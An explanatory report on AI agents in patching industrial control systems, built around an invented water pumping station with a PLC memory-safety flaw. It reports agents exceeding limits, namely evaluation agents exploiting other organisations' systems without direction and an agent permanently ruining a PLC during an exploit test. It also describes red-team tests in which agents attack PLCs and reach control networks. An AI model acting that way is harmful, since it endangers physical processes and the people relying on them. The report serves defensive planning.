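# Patching industrial control systems with AI agents: finding, fixing, verifying and installing

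## Control systems, patches and AI agents

Operational technology (OT) is the programmable hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the machines on an assembly line. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, including its controllers, operator screens, servers and networks. The software in these systems has security flaws, and the usual fix is a patch, a change to software or firmware that removes the flaw. Office computers receive patches more or less automatically, but in a plant people test each patch and choose when to install it, because a wrong change can stop production or hurt someone. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could take over part of that work, and how much depends on the equipment as much as on the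 models.

### From the sensor to the office network

The smallest working unit of a control system is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the level the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, that acts on the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and drives actuators in a fixed repeating cycle. Operators watch the process and change set points on an operator screen. Engineers write the control program on a separate computer, the engineering workstation, and download it to the PLC.

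Plants commonly sort all this equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the business. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six other countries, still describes the model as widely accepted.

| Level | Equipment | Example in a water utility |
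|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Level gauge, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | The PLC in a pumping station |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The station's operator screen |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Server that stores measurements from every station |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, e-mail |

The levels matter for security because firewalls can restrict traffic between them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to Levels 2, 1 or 0. Many plants also put a buffer network, or DMZ, between the office and the control system.

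A PLC can be easier to reach from the internet than the several firewalls in a plant's design suggest. Remote field sites often have a separate connection for diagnosis and repair, as NIST notes, and this connection can lead straight to the lower levels. *SoK*, a survey of PLC security by López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024), also describes a shift in controllers towards web services and cloud links. It notes that Siemens's S7-1500 has up to four Ethernet ports, while the older S7-300 needed an expansion module to have any.

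### One scan cycle

A PLC repeats the same short routine for as long as it runs. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, a paper on proving PLC programs correct, break one pass, called a scan cycle, into four steps:

1. The PLC copies all its inputs into memory at once, which freezes a snapshot of the process.
2. It runs the control program from start to finish. The program reads only the snapshot and writes its results to a second area of memory.
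3. It copies those results to the output modules, which drive the actuators.
4. It does its housekeeping: it handles network traffic, updates diagnostic records and resets the watchdog, a timer that checks whether the cycle is still running on time.

Then it starts again. A cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. If the tank level falls below the starting mark just after the snapshot, the program finishes its pass with the old value, and the pump starts one cycle later.

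This routine makes a PLC awkward to patch. Each cycle has a time limit, and if a cycle runs too long, the watchdog puts the PLC into a fault mode, as López-Morales and colleagues describe. A patch that adds a few safety checks could therefore stop the plant even if its logic is correct. The program also carries values from one cycle to the next, such as a timer that keeps a hot motor from restarting too soon, and a patch that resets the timer changes what the motor does. In the scheme that Dantas and colleagues describe, one processor handles both the network traffic and the control program, so a fault in the code that answers web requests can also stop the pump control.

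Changes to the control program itself leave even less room for error. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on analysing compiled PLC programs, points out that small edits to the logic may directly alter the physical process.

### Safety instrumented systems

Control failures in refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants can kill people, so these plants usually have a safety instrumented system. This is a separate control system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when it exceeds set limits. For example, if the pressure in a reactor rises above a fixed threshold, the safety system shuts the feed valve, whatever the PLC is commanding.

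The safety system is separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure of the control system cannot disable the protection as well. Traditionally, the two shared no wires and no network. The separation also limits the damage from an attack on the PLC or a bad patch to it, because the safety system should still be able to stop the plant safely. It does not protect production, since a patch that drives the process past a limit and trips the safety system still causes an outage.

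NIST also describes newer designs that link control and safety systems, sometimes in a single device from a single vendor. These designs must meet the same safety standard, IEC 61511, and the link gives operators useful information. But a change to one system could also affect the other, so somebody has to check whether it can before assuming that the safety system will catch a mistake.

### Four things that get patched

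"Patching the control system" can mean changing any of four things, and different people hold the knowledge and the right to change each.

The operator screens, servers and engineering workstations run ordinary operating systems and applications. The operating system's supplier writes its patches, as it does for office computers. The plant owner installs them, but usually waits for the control-system supplier to confirm that its own software still works afterwards. The standard reference on patch management is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) technical report *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), which Standards Australia (2025) adopted unchanged under the same title. Peterson (2023), in *IEC 62443's Future Encyclopedia Brittanica and AI*, quotes the IEC report's rule that suppliers should check every patch for compatibility, including patches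 from the makers of operating systems and third-party software. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, lists lack of supplier approval among the reasons patches are not installed, along with hardware that cannot take the patch and owners who reject a patch because it crashed the equipment.

Firmware is the software built into a device. In a PLC it includes the real-time operating system and the runtime, the layer that runs and supervises the control program. The device maker normally keeps the source code, so the owner can rarely write a firmware patch. Instead, the owner receives a finished file from the maker and loads it from a memory card or over the network.

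The control program is specific to the plant and is usually written by an integrator, a firm that assembles a control system from several makers' devices, or by the owner's control engineers. Most such programs are ladder diagrams, a graphical notation that imitates the relay circuits PLCs replaced. Dantas and colleagues put the notation's share at over 60% of the installed base in North American and Japanese manufacturing. The other language that matters here is structured text, which resembles Pascal. The device maker does not write the control program, and new firmware will not fix a mistake in it.

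Configuration is everything people set without writing code, such as set points, passwords, firewall rules and which network services are switched on. The owner can usually change it or ask the integrator to. Changing it is often the quickest way to keep a flaw from being exploited. NIST recommends disabling unused ports and services, but only after testing that this does not disrupt operation, since a service that looks idle may carry an alarm.

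An owner who is able to patch a control system may still need the vendor's approval. Support sometimes comes from a single vendor, and NIST warns that owners can lose that support if they install third-party software without its approval. The same risk would apply to a firmware patch that an agent wrote for the owner, even if the patch worked.

### Why plants patch late

Security staff in an office worry first about the confidentiality and integrity of data. In OT, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and even a moment's downtime may be unacceptable. At a waterworks, for example, a stranger gains little by learning the level in a tank, but a pump that stops at the wrong time leaves people without water. Rebooting a controller to close a data leak may well do more harm than good, even though rebooting an office server for the same purpose is worthwhile.

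Owners plan outages days or weeks ahead, and most install patches during maintenance windows, which are planned periods when staff may stop and alter equipment. According to the IEC, these windows can come quarterly, yearly or less often, and some extremely critical systems have none.

The equipment is also old. NIST puts the life of office hardware at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15, sometimes longer, while IEC describes OT lifetimes of decades. Replacing a working installation means paying again for both the installation and its reliability and safety testing. Meanwhile, the supplier may stop issuing patches, and the device may lack the memory for modern protections.

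Security is still just as important in a plant, because an attacker who can command a pump endangers both safety and supply. Leaving the flaw in place is therefore also a risk. The IEC treats patching as a risk decision. The owner may delay a patch that costs more than the risk it removes, but must always make that assessment.

### The work an agent would take on

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task of many steps with tools such as a terminal, a debugger or a test bench. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the usual parts of an agent as the model, external tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow. CISA's definition is wider and includes any software that uses AI models to make decisions and start actions on its own. An agent can suggest a patch, as a chatbot can, but it can also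 compile the patch, test it and, with the right permissions, install it.

Remediation is any work that removes the danger from a flaw, whether by a patch, a configuration change or a new device. A compensating measure is a protection placed around a device that stays unpatched, such as a network filter. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes these measures as layers around old equipment that don't change its core software or hardware. A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real, and it should stop working once the patch is installed. Patch verification means establishing that the patch removes the cause of the flaw and breaks nothing the plant relies on. Establishing that nothing breaks is probably harder, since few plants have a complete written account of what they rely on.

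In order, the work runs like this:

1. Find the flaws in the plant and decide which to fix first.
2. Write the fix.
3. Verify it.
4. Test it on a copy of the plant. The copy may be a software model of the plant and its controllers (a digital twin) or a real controller running against a simulated process (hardware in the loop).
5. Install it, subject to management of change, the plant's formal review and approval of alterations.
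6. Where no patch can go in, put compensating measures around the device.

At every step, the owner must also decide what an agent may do without a person. IEC's account covers only part of this list because it starts once a patch exists. It gives eleven possible states for the patch, from "available" to "installed". In this account, the supplier tests the patch and then the owner tests it again.

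### An invented pumping station

The station described here is an invented example, with ordinary equipment and one ordinary flaw, for trying out each step of the work.

A town's water utility owns the station, which lifts treated water from a reservoir to a tank on a hill. The tank supplies the town by gravity, and a full tank lasts about eight hours at average demand. The station has two identical pumps, A and B, and either can meet demand alone. The control program runs one pump at a time, swaps them daily and starts the idle pump if the running one fails.

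A single PLC controls both pumps. It is twelve years old, and its maker still issues firmware for it. It reads the tank level, the pressure in the outlet pipe and the state of each pump. Its scan cycle is 20 milliseconds, and its watchdog limit is 100 milliseconds. An integrator wrote the ladder diagram, and the utility has a copy. The operator screen beside the PLC is a small industrial computer with an ordinary operating system. A pressure switch, independent of the PLC, cuts power to both pumps if the outlet pressure passes 10 bar. A station of this size has no full safety instrumented system. If the PLC stops, both pumps stop, and a technician has to drive about 40 minutes to the station to run them by hand.

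The vendor's remote connection is an always-on cellular router that the PLC's maker uses to diagnose faults. It connects to the same small network as the PLC and the operator screen, so anyone who gets through it reaches Level 1 without passing through the utility's office network or its firewalls.

The flaw is in the PLC's web interface, a set of status pages that the utility's technicians and the maker's engineers both use. The pumps do not need it, but this model has no setting to turn it off. The firmware copies one field of each incoming request into a 256-byte space in memory without checking the field's length, so a longer field overwrites adjacent memory. This is a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a program read or write outside the memory reserved for it. Sending such a request requires no password. A crude request crashes the PLC, and a carefully built one might let an attacker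 run code on it and command the pumps. The second pump does not provide a backup in either case because it depends on the same PLC.

Only the maker can rebuild the firmware from source. Loading a new version restarts the PLC and takes it out of action for about ten minutes. A full tank can easily meet demand for that long. If the PLC fails to restart, the tank will run dry within eight hours, or sooner at peak demand, unless someone is there to run the pumps by hand.

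## How fast attackers and defenders can move

At the pumping station, an attacker needs only one request that works, while the utility needs new firmware from the maker, a test, an approval and a technician who drives out to load it. AI agents can speed up work on both sides, though probably not every step equally. When researchers test agents on industrial equipment, they mostly test them as attackers. The good data on finding and fixing flaws comes from ordinary software.

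### Agents against industrial equipment

Industrial plants have had some protection because their systems are unusual. The expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology (OT) often deter hackers, according to *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). In 2026, several groups measured how much of that expertise an AI agent can supply.

The consulting firm Booz Allen gave leading AI models eight attack scenarios in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. The models met all eight goals and moved a robot arm within minutes, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026). *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models reached the industrial control network from the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes. The models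 were unfamiliar with the systems and adapted when something blocked their way.

The 16 minutes don't include the time an attacker needs to breach the edge of the network. Eight scenarios are also a small sample, and Booz Allen, which built the laboratory, has a commercial interest because it sells a product that simulates AI attackers. Still, a plant that relies on the layers between its office and its controllers should assume that those layers will delay an attacker by only minutes unless somebody is watching them.

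An earlier Booz Allen test, on a live corporate network, had a different result. The firm gave each of 18 models an attacking machine but no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, completed the intrusion. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking disappeared with added software, and Booz Allen itself warned against reading much into it. Tests of models without supporting software may therefore understate what an attacker with ordinary tools can do.

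An attacker who reaches a controller must still find a way to harm the process it runs. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. It connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes and tested five families of models on every combination. The agent started with network access to the PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It had to work out how to communicate with that PLC and which of its values mattered. An attack succeeded only if the process stayed in the harmful state for a set time. Fixed rules determined success from records the agent could not alter, so an agent's mistaken belief that it had succeeded did not count.

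The researchers ran 240 attempts, which took 118 hours of PLC time, or about half an hour each:

| Where the attempt ended | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent could read any valid data from the PLC | 98 | 41% |
| After a valid read, but before it changed a value that mattered | 5 | 2% |
| After it changed such a value, without lasting harm | 62 | 26% |
| Lasting harm to the simulated process | 75 | 31% |

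Most attempts that failed did so early, before the agent could read the PLC. Agents that could read the PLC went on to cause lasting harm in more than half of their attempts. They successfully attacked each of the 16 pairings of PLC and process at least once. Among agents that had changed a relevant value, the share that caused lasting harm rose from 44.2% to 64.0% when they had a fuller view of the process. An attacker who could read the station's operator screen might benefit in the same way.

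The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the agents started with network access and the processes were simplified models. It was harder in others, because the agents had to follow rules that a real attacker would ignore. These rules limited how often they could send requests and barred them from managing the controller itself.

These agents did not need a software flaw because they used the ordinary functions for reading and writing a PLC's values. Patching the firmware of the station's web interface would not have stopped them, but keeping unauthorized users off the network would have.

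The security company Forescout tested a case closer to the station's flaw. Its researchers already had a working exploit (an input that uses a flaw to attack a device) for a memory-safety flaw in a WAGO PLC. They asked Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to adapt it to a similar WAGO PLC, with the physical device available for testing but no source code.

The attack worked, but developing it was slow. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. The researchers had to steer Claude out of dead ends, and they switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the larger Claude Opus 4.6 partway through. Once the hard part was done, Claude produced two working versions of the attack in only 12 minutes. A later attempt to extend the attack permanently ruined the PLC.

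Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that "the AI did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously". Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI, and with the PLC intact. The test therefore measures how much an agent could help an expert when using models that Anthropic has since replaced. It is weak evidence of what a novice could do, and $535.74 is probably a poor guide to next year's price.

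That price also overestimates the cost of causing an outage. It was for running code on the device, but Claude had already crashed the PLC at an earlier stage, which Forescout did not count as the difficult part. At the pumping station, a crash is enough to stop both pumps. An attacker who accidentally ruins the PLC does more damage, because the utility then has to find a replacement for a twelve-year-old device.

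Forescout concludes from the ruined PLC that defenders face a more immediate risk from an authorised agent that takes a wrong action on a physical system than from an agent that decides to attack one. An owner's agent could make the same kind of mistake while testing a patch.

### How well agents find and fix flaws in ordinary software

No comparable set of tests covers defence on industrial equipment, so the best measure of it comes from software in general. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence up to November 2026. AI agents sifted more than 50,000 sources and scored the results, and two of the researchers then checked every result kept in the review. The review includes firmware but not industrial plants, and its ratings do not cover installing patches.

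One rating scheme assigns a level of autonomy to each of four tasks: finding a flaw, proving it is real, writing a patch and checking a patch. The levels are modelled on those car engineers use for automated driving.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a human, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a human sets |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, with a human to prepare each target or help when it gets stuck |
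| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human intervention |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them over long periods |

On this scale, Forescout's exploit would rate A3 at most.

The second scale measures correctness from C0 to C3. At C0, most results are wrong, so the autonomy level does not count. At C1, most results are correct. At C2, they are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. C3 means meeting the C2 standard on code that experts and automated tools had examined for years.

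Correctness here is the share of delivered results that are right, so it doesn't count anything the system missed. An agent that reports ten flaws in a PLC's firmware, nine of them real, would still reach C2 if it overlooked another fifty. This measure is sensible for an attacker, who needs only one flaw, but much less informative for an owner who wants to know whether the firmware is now safe.

Lbath and colleagues give these as the highest ratings by early November 2026, excluding model developers' internal tests. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.

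| Task | Systems for selected partners | Public systems | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Prove it is real | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Write a patch | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A4, C1 (inferred) |
| Check a patch | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 |

AI agents' ability to fix flaws trails their ability to find them, though not by much. Agents first found flaws without help around June 2025, and by October some, including Google's CodeMender, were also writing patches without help. The gap was longer for expert-quality work, which agents achieved in finding flaws in August 2025 but in patching only in September 2026, judging largely by the record of OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for partners. The researchers suspect that part of this delay is because people rarely report whether patches hold up.

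Outside parties have confirmed the top ratings for finding and proving flaws, but most of the evidence on checking patches comes from the companies that built the checkers. Leaving out results that rest only on a developer's word delays the date at which agents could check patches unaided by almost a year, to September 2026, and drops public systems to A3. An owner who wants to hand patch checking to an agent therefore has less evidence to rely on than the table suggests.

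Only finding and proving have reached A5, and only at the laboratories. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems without human direction. Patching has no equivalent, perhaps because a patch does nothing until the owner accepts it, while an agent can break into a system uninvited.

In 2025 the evidence had looked more favourable to defenders. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave agents descriptions of 40 real flaws and asked them either to exploit or to patch each one. Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running o4-mini, patched 90% and exploited 32.5%. But without a description, no agent found more than about one flaw in eight.

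AI agents have become much better at finding vulnerabilities since then, so the 2025 result no longer describes the balance between attack and defence. It may also have overstated how well the patches worked. *BountyBench* counted a patch as successful if it stopped the known exploit and the software still passed its tests. Such a patch can leave the underlying flaw in place, and Lbath and colleagues treat those checks as necessary but insufficient.

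The part of the result that has held up is that agents are good at drafting fixes for flaws somebody has already described. On a newer benchmark of real flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. A PLC maker would therefore not need access to a restricted model to get useful drafts.

### More findings, but no faster fixes

If agents can find and fix flaws, public records should show more of both. They do show many more flaws being found. Organisations published 39,638 CVE records, the standard public entries for disclosed flaws, from January to October 2025, and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

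Lbath and colleagues found that the share of new flaws rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Among flaws in code of known age, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. This trend could seriously affect plants because they run a lot of old code, but the dated records come mostly from the Linux kernel and don't directly cover PLCs.

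It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Records that credit an AI system make up 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's total in 2026. This is a minimum, since most records name no tool.

Vendors take about as long to fix flaws as they did a decade ago. In a study of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors, the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Since disclosures have more than doubled, keeping that pace could even count as an achievement.

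But the median could hide problems. The programme gives vendors 120 days, and people tend to finish work shortly before a deadline. The median also covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so it would stay the same even if the number of unfixed flaws grew. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but it is based on only 28 cases from six weeks.

Many reported vulnerabilities remain unfixed. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports straight to the maintainers of other people's software, and by November 2026 the maintainers had fixed 165, or 5%. The share fixed was 25% among reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, and it ranged from 5% to 26% across the programmes that send reports in bulk. Google's Big Sleep, which sends a small number of carefully chosen reports, had 82 of 87 fixed.

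Maintainers were already swamped before these AI models arrived. Between 2019 and 2023, they fixed 26% of the reports from Syzbot, an older automated bug finder, within 90 days. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the severity of the bugs they report, so how the reports were delivered cannot explain the whole difference.

Software vendors seem to fix many more flaws when they search their own code. Three vendors that did so shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. Google's Chrome team, which already handles outside reports quickly, fixed the flaws in reports that credit an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days. By analogy, a PLC maker that runs agents on its own firmware might keep up, while one that waits for outside reports could end up with a backlog. The station's owner has no say in which approach the maker takes.

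### Whether attacks are coming sooner

Sources appear to disagree about whether attackers are getting faster. The security company Mandiant puts the average gap between a patch and the first attack anyone observed at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 5 days for 2023 and an estimated minus 7 days for 2025. The minus sign means that, on average, the attack came before the patch. Lbath and colleagues studied CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. For flaws added within 90 days of disclosure, the median delay between disclosure and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were in the catalogue by the day of disclosure, with no trend.

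Both figures can be right. A few attacks that start months before a patch greatly lower an average but barely change a median. The figures are also measured from different moments, one from the patch and the other from the public record. Most of the drop in Mandiant's figure happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so it is weak evidence about AI.

The catalogue data for 2026 covers only flaws published up to mid-July, so the study's figures would not show any jump in the autumn. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026).

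The NCSC and CISA, in an alert of 30 November, both said that agents add speed and scale to tactics defenders already know, and the NCSC described no new kinds of attack. This is compatible with a flat time to attack, because that measure records only when somebody first uses a flaw. It does not change with the number of victims the attacker then hits, or with whether getting from the office network to the pumps takes 16 minutes or a week.

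The recorded attacks on industrial targets fit the agencies' account. In January 2026 an intruder got into a water utility's office network and used Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server that links the office to the control systems. *AI in the Breach*, by the OT security company Dragos, finds that the techniques were well documented in public and attributes the difference to how quickly the AI models put them to use. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, summarises an industry coalition's November report, which cites similar warnings from CISA. Attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers with familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet.

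Attackers can do a lot of damage with simple methods. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water utilities in 12 US states. They changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods. The article does not say whether the attackers used AI.

Lbath and colleagues confirm that attackers have used agents, but found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to them. They leave open whether defenders have absorbed the extra findings or attackers have yet to use these systems at scale. Given the agencies' warnings, the second explanation seems less reassuring than it did in the summer. It would also be unwise to count on restricting the strongest models, because open-weight models match their scores on security benchmarks about eight months later.

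Demonstrations already show much faster exploit development than recorded cases do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote working browser exploits from public patches within hours. Browsers are very different from PLCs, and Forescout's experience suggests that firmware is harder. But if the same becomes possible for firmware, attackers could use a newly released patch to find the flaw and write an exploit months before most plants reach their next maintenance window and can install the patch.

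### Where the gap lies

Installing fixes is the biggest problem for plants, followed by checking them. Writing them is the smallest of the three, at least where the maker uses agents on its own code.

Even offices install patches slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of an organisation's machines. They also cite the telecoms company Verizon, which reports that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. The researchers deduce, and label it as a deduction, that the time to install a fix may now be the critical delay. The case for this is stronger in a plant, where every installation may need an outage.

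In a rough example, the maker takes 100 days to release a patch, close to the median above, and the plant has one maintenance window a year. If the patch can arrive at any time of year, it waits about 180 days on average for the window, so the flaw stays open for about 280 days. If an agent cut the maker's time to 10 days, the total would fall to about 190 days. If the maker still took 100 days but the plant held a window every quarter, the total would fall to about 145 days.

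The pumping station is easier to patch. A full tank easily lasts through the restart, so the utility could install a patch in any week when it can spare a technician, and most of the delay comes from the maker. An agent that writes fixes is therefore worth more to an owner whose equipment is easy to stop.

Installation time also depends partly on checking. If owners trusted the check, they could spend less time on testing and approval, but someone would still have to drive to the station and restart the system.

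Defenders have gained speed mostly in preparing for attacks. Anthropic reports that PNNL, a US national laboratory, used Claude in summer 2025 to reconstruct an attack for a simulation. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. A system's owner can use such a reconstruction to see which defences fail, but someone still has to change them.

Once an intruder is inside, patching is too slow to stop them. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes a simulation for one of the company's own products in which an automated attacker took over an entire office domain in six minutes. The office security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the commander's approval of a response. Defences against an attack that fast must be in place beforehand, and operators must already be able to work without the controller. In a survey by the SANS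 Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

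## Finding the flaws in a plant and deciding which to fix first

The utility in the example knows which PLC it has and what is wrong with it, but many owners know neither. Before they fix anything, they have to list their devices and firmware versions, match the list to published advisories, confirm that each flaw is present and within an attacker's reach, and rank the flaws that remain. Most of this work concerns flaws already published, so it depends more on careful record-keeping than on skill at discovering new ones.

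### Listing the devices

An asset inventory lists the devices in a plant in enough detail to show which flaws apply to each. For the station's PLC, it would give the maker, model, hardware revision, firmware version, network address and the pumps it controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre publishes joint guidance that treats an inventory as necessary for a defensible network. *CISA Offers Guidance for Securing OT Systems* summarises a later guide from CISA, the FBI, the UK's NCSC and other partners. That guide also recommends using software bills of materials, which are makers' lists of the components in their products.

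Owners can discover devices passively or actively. Dragos defines a passive tool as one that monitors traffic already on the network, and an active tool as one that contacts the device. Passive monitoring is safer because it gives the controller no extra work, but it shows only what crosses the network, as Nozomi Networks acknowledges in a guide to US federal security rules. It could miss a spare PLC that stays silent until the main one fails, or pick up a device's traffic for months without revealing the firmware version. Nozomi, which sells monitoring tools, fills such gaps by querying devices in their own protocols.

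An AI agent can help list a plant's devices by comparing drawings, purchase orders and backups of control programs with captured network traffic. If a drawing and a backup show different firmware versions, the agent should report the conflict, since either could be out of date. It cannot list a device that appears in none of its sources, so somebody still has to walk through the plant.

Traffic records are often missing too. Dragos' *Launched*, which announces the company's 2026 review of OT security, reports that only 46% of the company's assessments found adequate monitoring of the OT network. Dragos sells such monitoring and its clients are not a random sample, but an agent would still have little traffic data to use in many plants. Lee (2026), who runs Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that AI will make the problem worse,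 because owners who already can't establish the cause of an incident will find it harder once AI systems also make decisions in the plant.

### Why a scan can stop an old controller

An office security scanner typically sends requests to many addresses and ports quickly, and some also send unusual requests to see how each service reacts. Either the volume of requests or the unusual requests can stop a PLC.

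Extra traffic lengthens a PLC's scan cycle. Suppose the station's PLC normally takes 20 milliseconds per cycle, each unexpected request adds half a millisecond, and the watchdog limit is 100 milliseconds. More than 160 unexpected requests in one cycle would then exceed the limit and put the PLC into fault mode. Many controllers prevent this by limiting the time they spend on traffic in each cycle, but an old one may not.

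Unusual requests can do harm even when sent slowly. Programmers of old firmware often assumed that only the maker's own tools would connect to it, so the code may not check what it receives. At the station, a scanner that tests the web interface with very long fields would stop both pumps, because it would send the same crude request that an attacker would use.

Queries are safer when they are ones the device maker's own software would send, and when they go to one device at a time at a slow rate. An agent with general-purpose tools is hard to restrict to such queries, because it may try a different tool when the first one gets no answer. A simple safeguard is to have the agent read captured traffic and let a separate program send any active queries from a short list of tested requests.

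### Matching devices to advisories

An advisory lists the product, the affected versions, the flaw and, ideally, the fix. CISA published 508 advisories on industrial control systems in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). An agent can check every advisory against a plant's inventory. It can also unpack a PLC's firmware file, identify the software libraries inside and look up their known flaws, including flaws the PLC's maker has published nothing about.

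Many of the likely errors involve version numbers. Suppose an advisory covers every version before 4.10 and the PLC runs 4.9. A tool that treats these as decimal numbers will rank 4.9 as the later version and clear a vulnerable device. Makers also sell one model in several hardware revisions, each with its own firmware. Sometimes they fix a library without changing its version number, which causes a false alarm.

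A language model can also invent details, such as a plausible firmware version when the inventory gives none, and the entry will look like all the others. The owner should therefore require the agent to cite evidence for every match, such as the packet or photographed label that shows the version, and to write "unknown" where it has none.

Even a perfect match can lead to a bad decision, because the advisories are unreliable. A Dragos press release reports that 25% of the vulnerabilities in two official US sources had incorrect scores in 2025 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. That figure depends on Dragos's view of the right score. About a quarter of advisories offered neither a patch nor a mitigation (25% in the announcement, 26% in the press release), which is easier to check. Dragos had to supply alternative mitigations for 52%.

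A PLC with no matching advisories can still be easy to attack, because some serious weaknesses have no advisory. Many industrial devices use protocols without authentication or encryption, and these design weaknesses may never receive a CVE identifier, as the security company Claroty points out in *Does BOD 26-04 Go Far Enough for CPS Security*. The agents in the PLCBench test needed only the ordinary functions of such protocols to cause lasting harm.

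### Confirming that a flaw is real and reachable

A match shows only that a device may have the flaw. In ordinary software, an agent can confirm the flaw by running a proof of vulnerability. At the pumping station, the proof would crash the PLC and stop both pumps, so the utility should run it only on an identical spare PLC at a bench. If it has no spare, it can read the exact version from the PLC and ask the maker whether that build contains the faulty code. An agent could also look for the unchecked copy in the firmware file, but it would then have to show that a web request can reach that code.

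An agent can find out who could send such a request by reading the router and firewall rules and tracing every permitted path to the PLC. The firewall rules will not show a modem that a contractor installed years ago, and Dragos found poor separation between office and OT networks in 81% of its assessments. The agent should therefore compare its paths with captured traffic. Any connection in the traffic proves that a path exists, but an attacker may still be the first to use a path that the traffic does not show.

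The main tests of AI agents do not measure how well they match a plant's devices to security advisories. Lbath and colleagues, for example, rate agents on finding and proving flaws. Nozomi advertises an AI assistant that identifies exposed devices, without giving an error rate. The closest evidence from industrial equipment is probably PLCBench, where most failed attempts ended before the agent could read the PLC. A plant owner's agent should do better because it can start with the plant's documents.

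Owners can measure the accuracy of the agent's device list themselves. A technician could read the model and version from 50 devices and compare them with the list. The error count should include devices the agent missed as well as versions it got wrong, because nobody will patch a device that is not on the list.

### The four questions in Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which ranks flaws for US federal agencies. It replaced two earlier directives that set fixed deadlines, and agencies no longer have to use CVSS scores. *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

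The ranking depends on four factors, each with two possible answers. The definitions come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the method:

- **Exposure:** can untrusted or unauthenticated people reach the device over a public network, such as the internet?
- **Known exploitation:** is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used?
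- **Automatability:** can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control?

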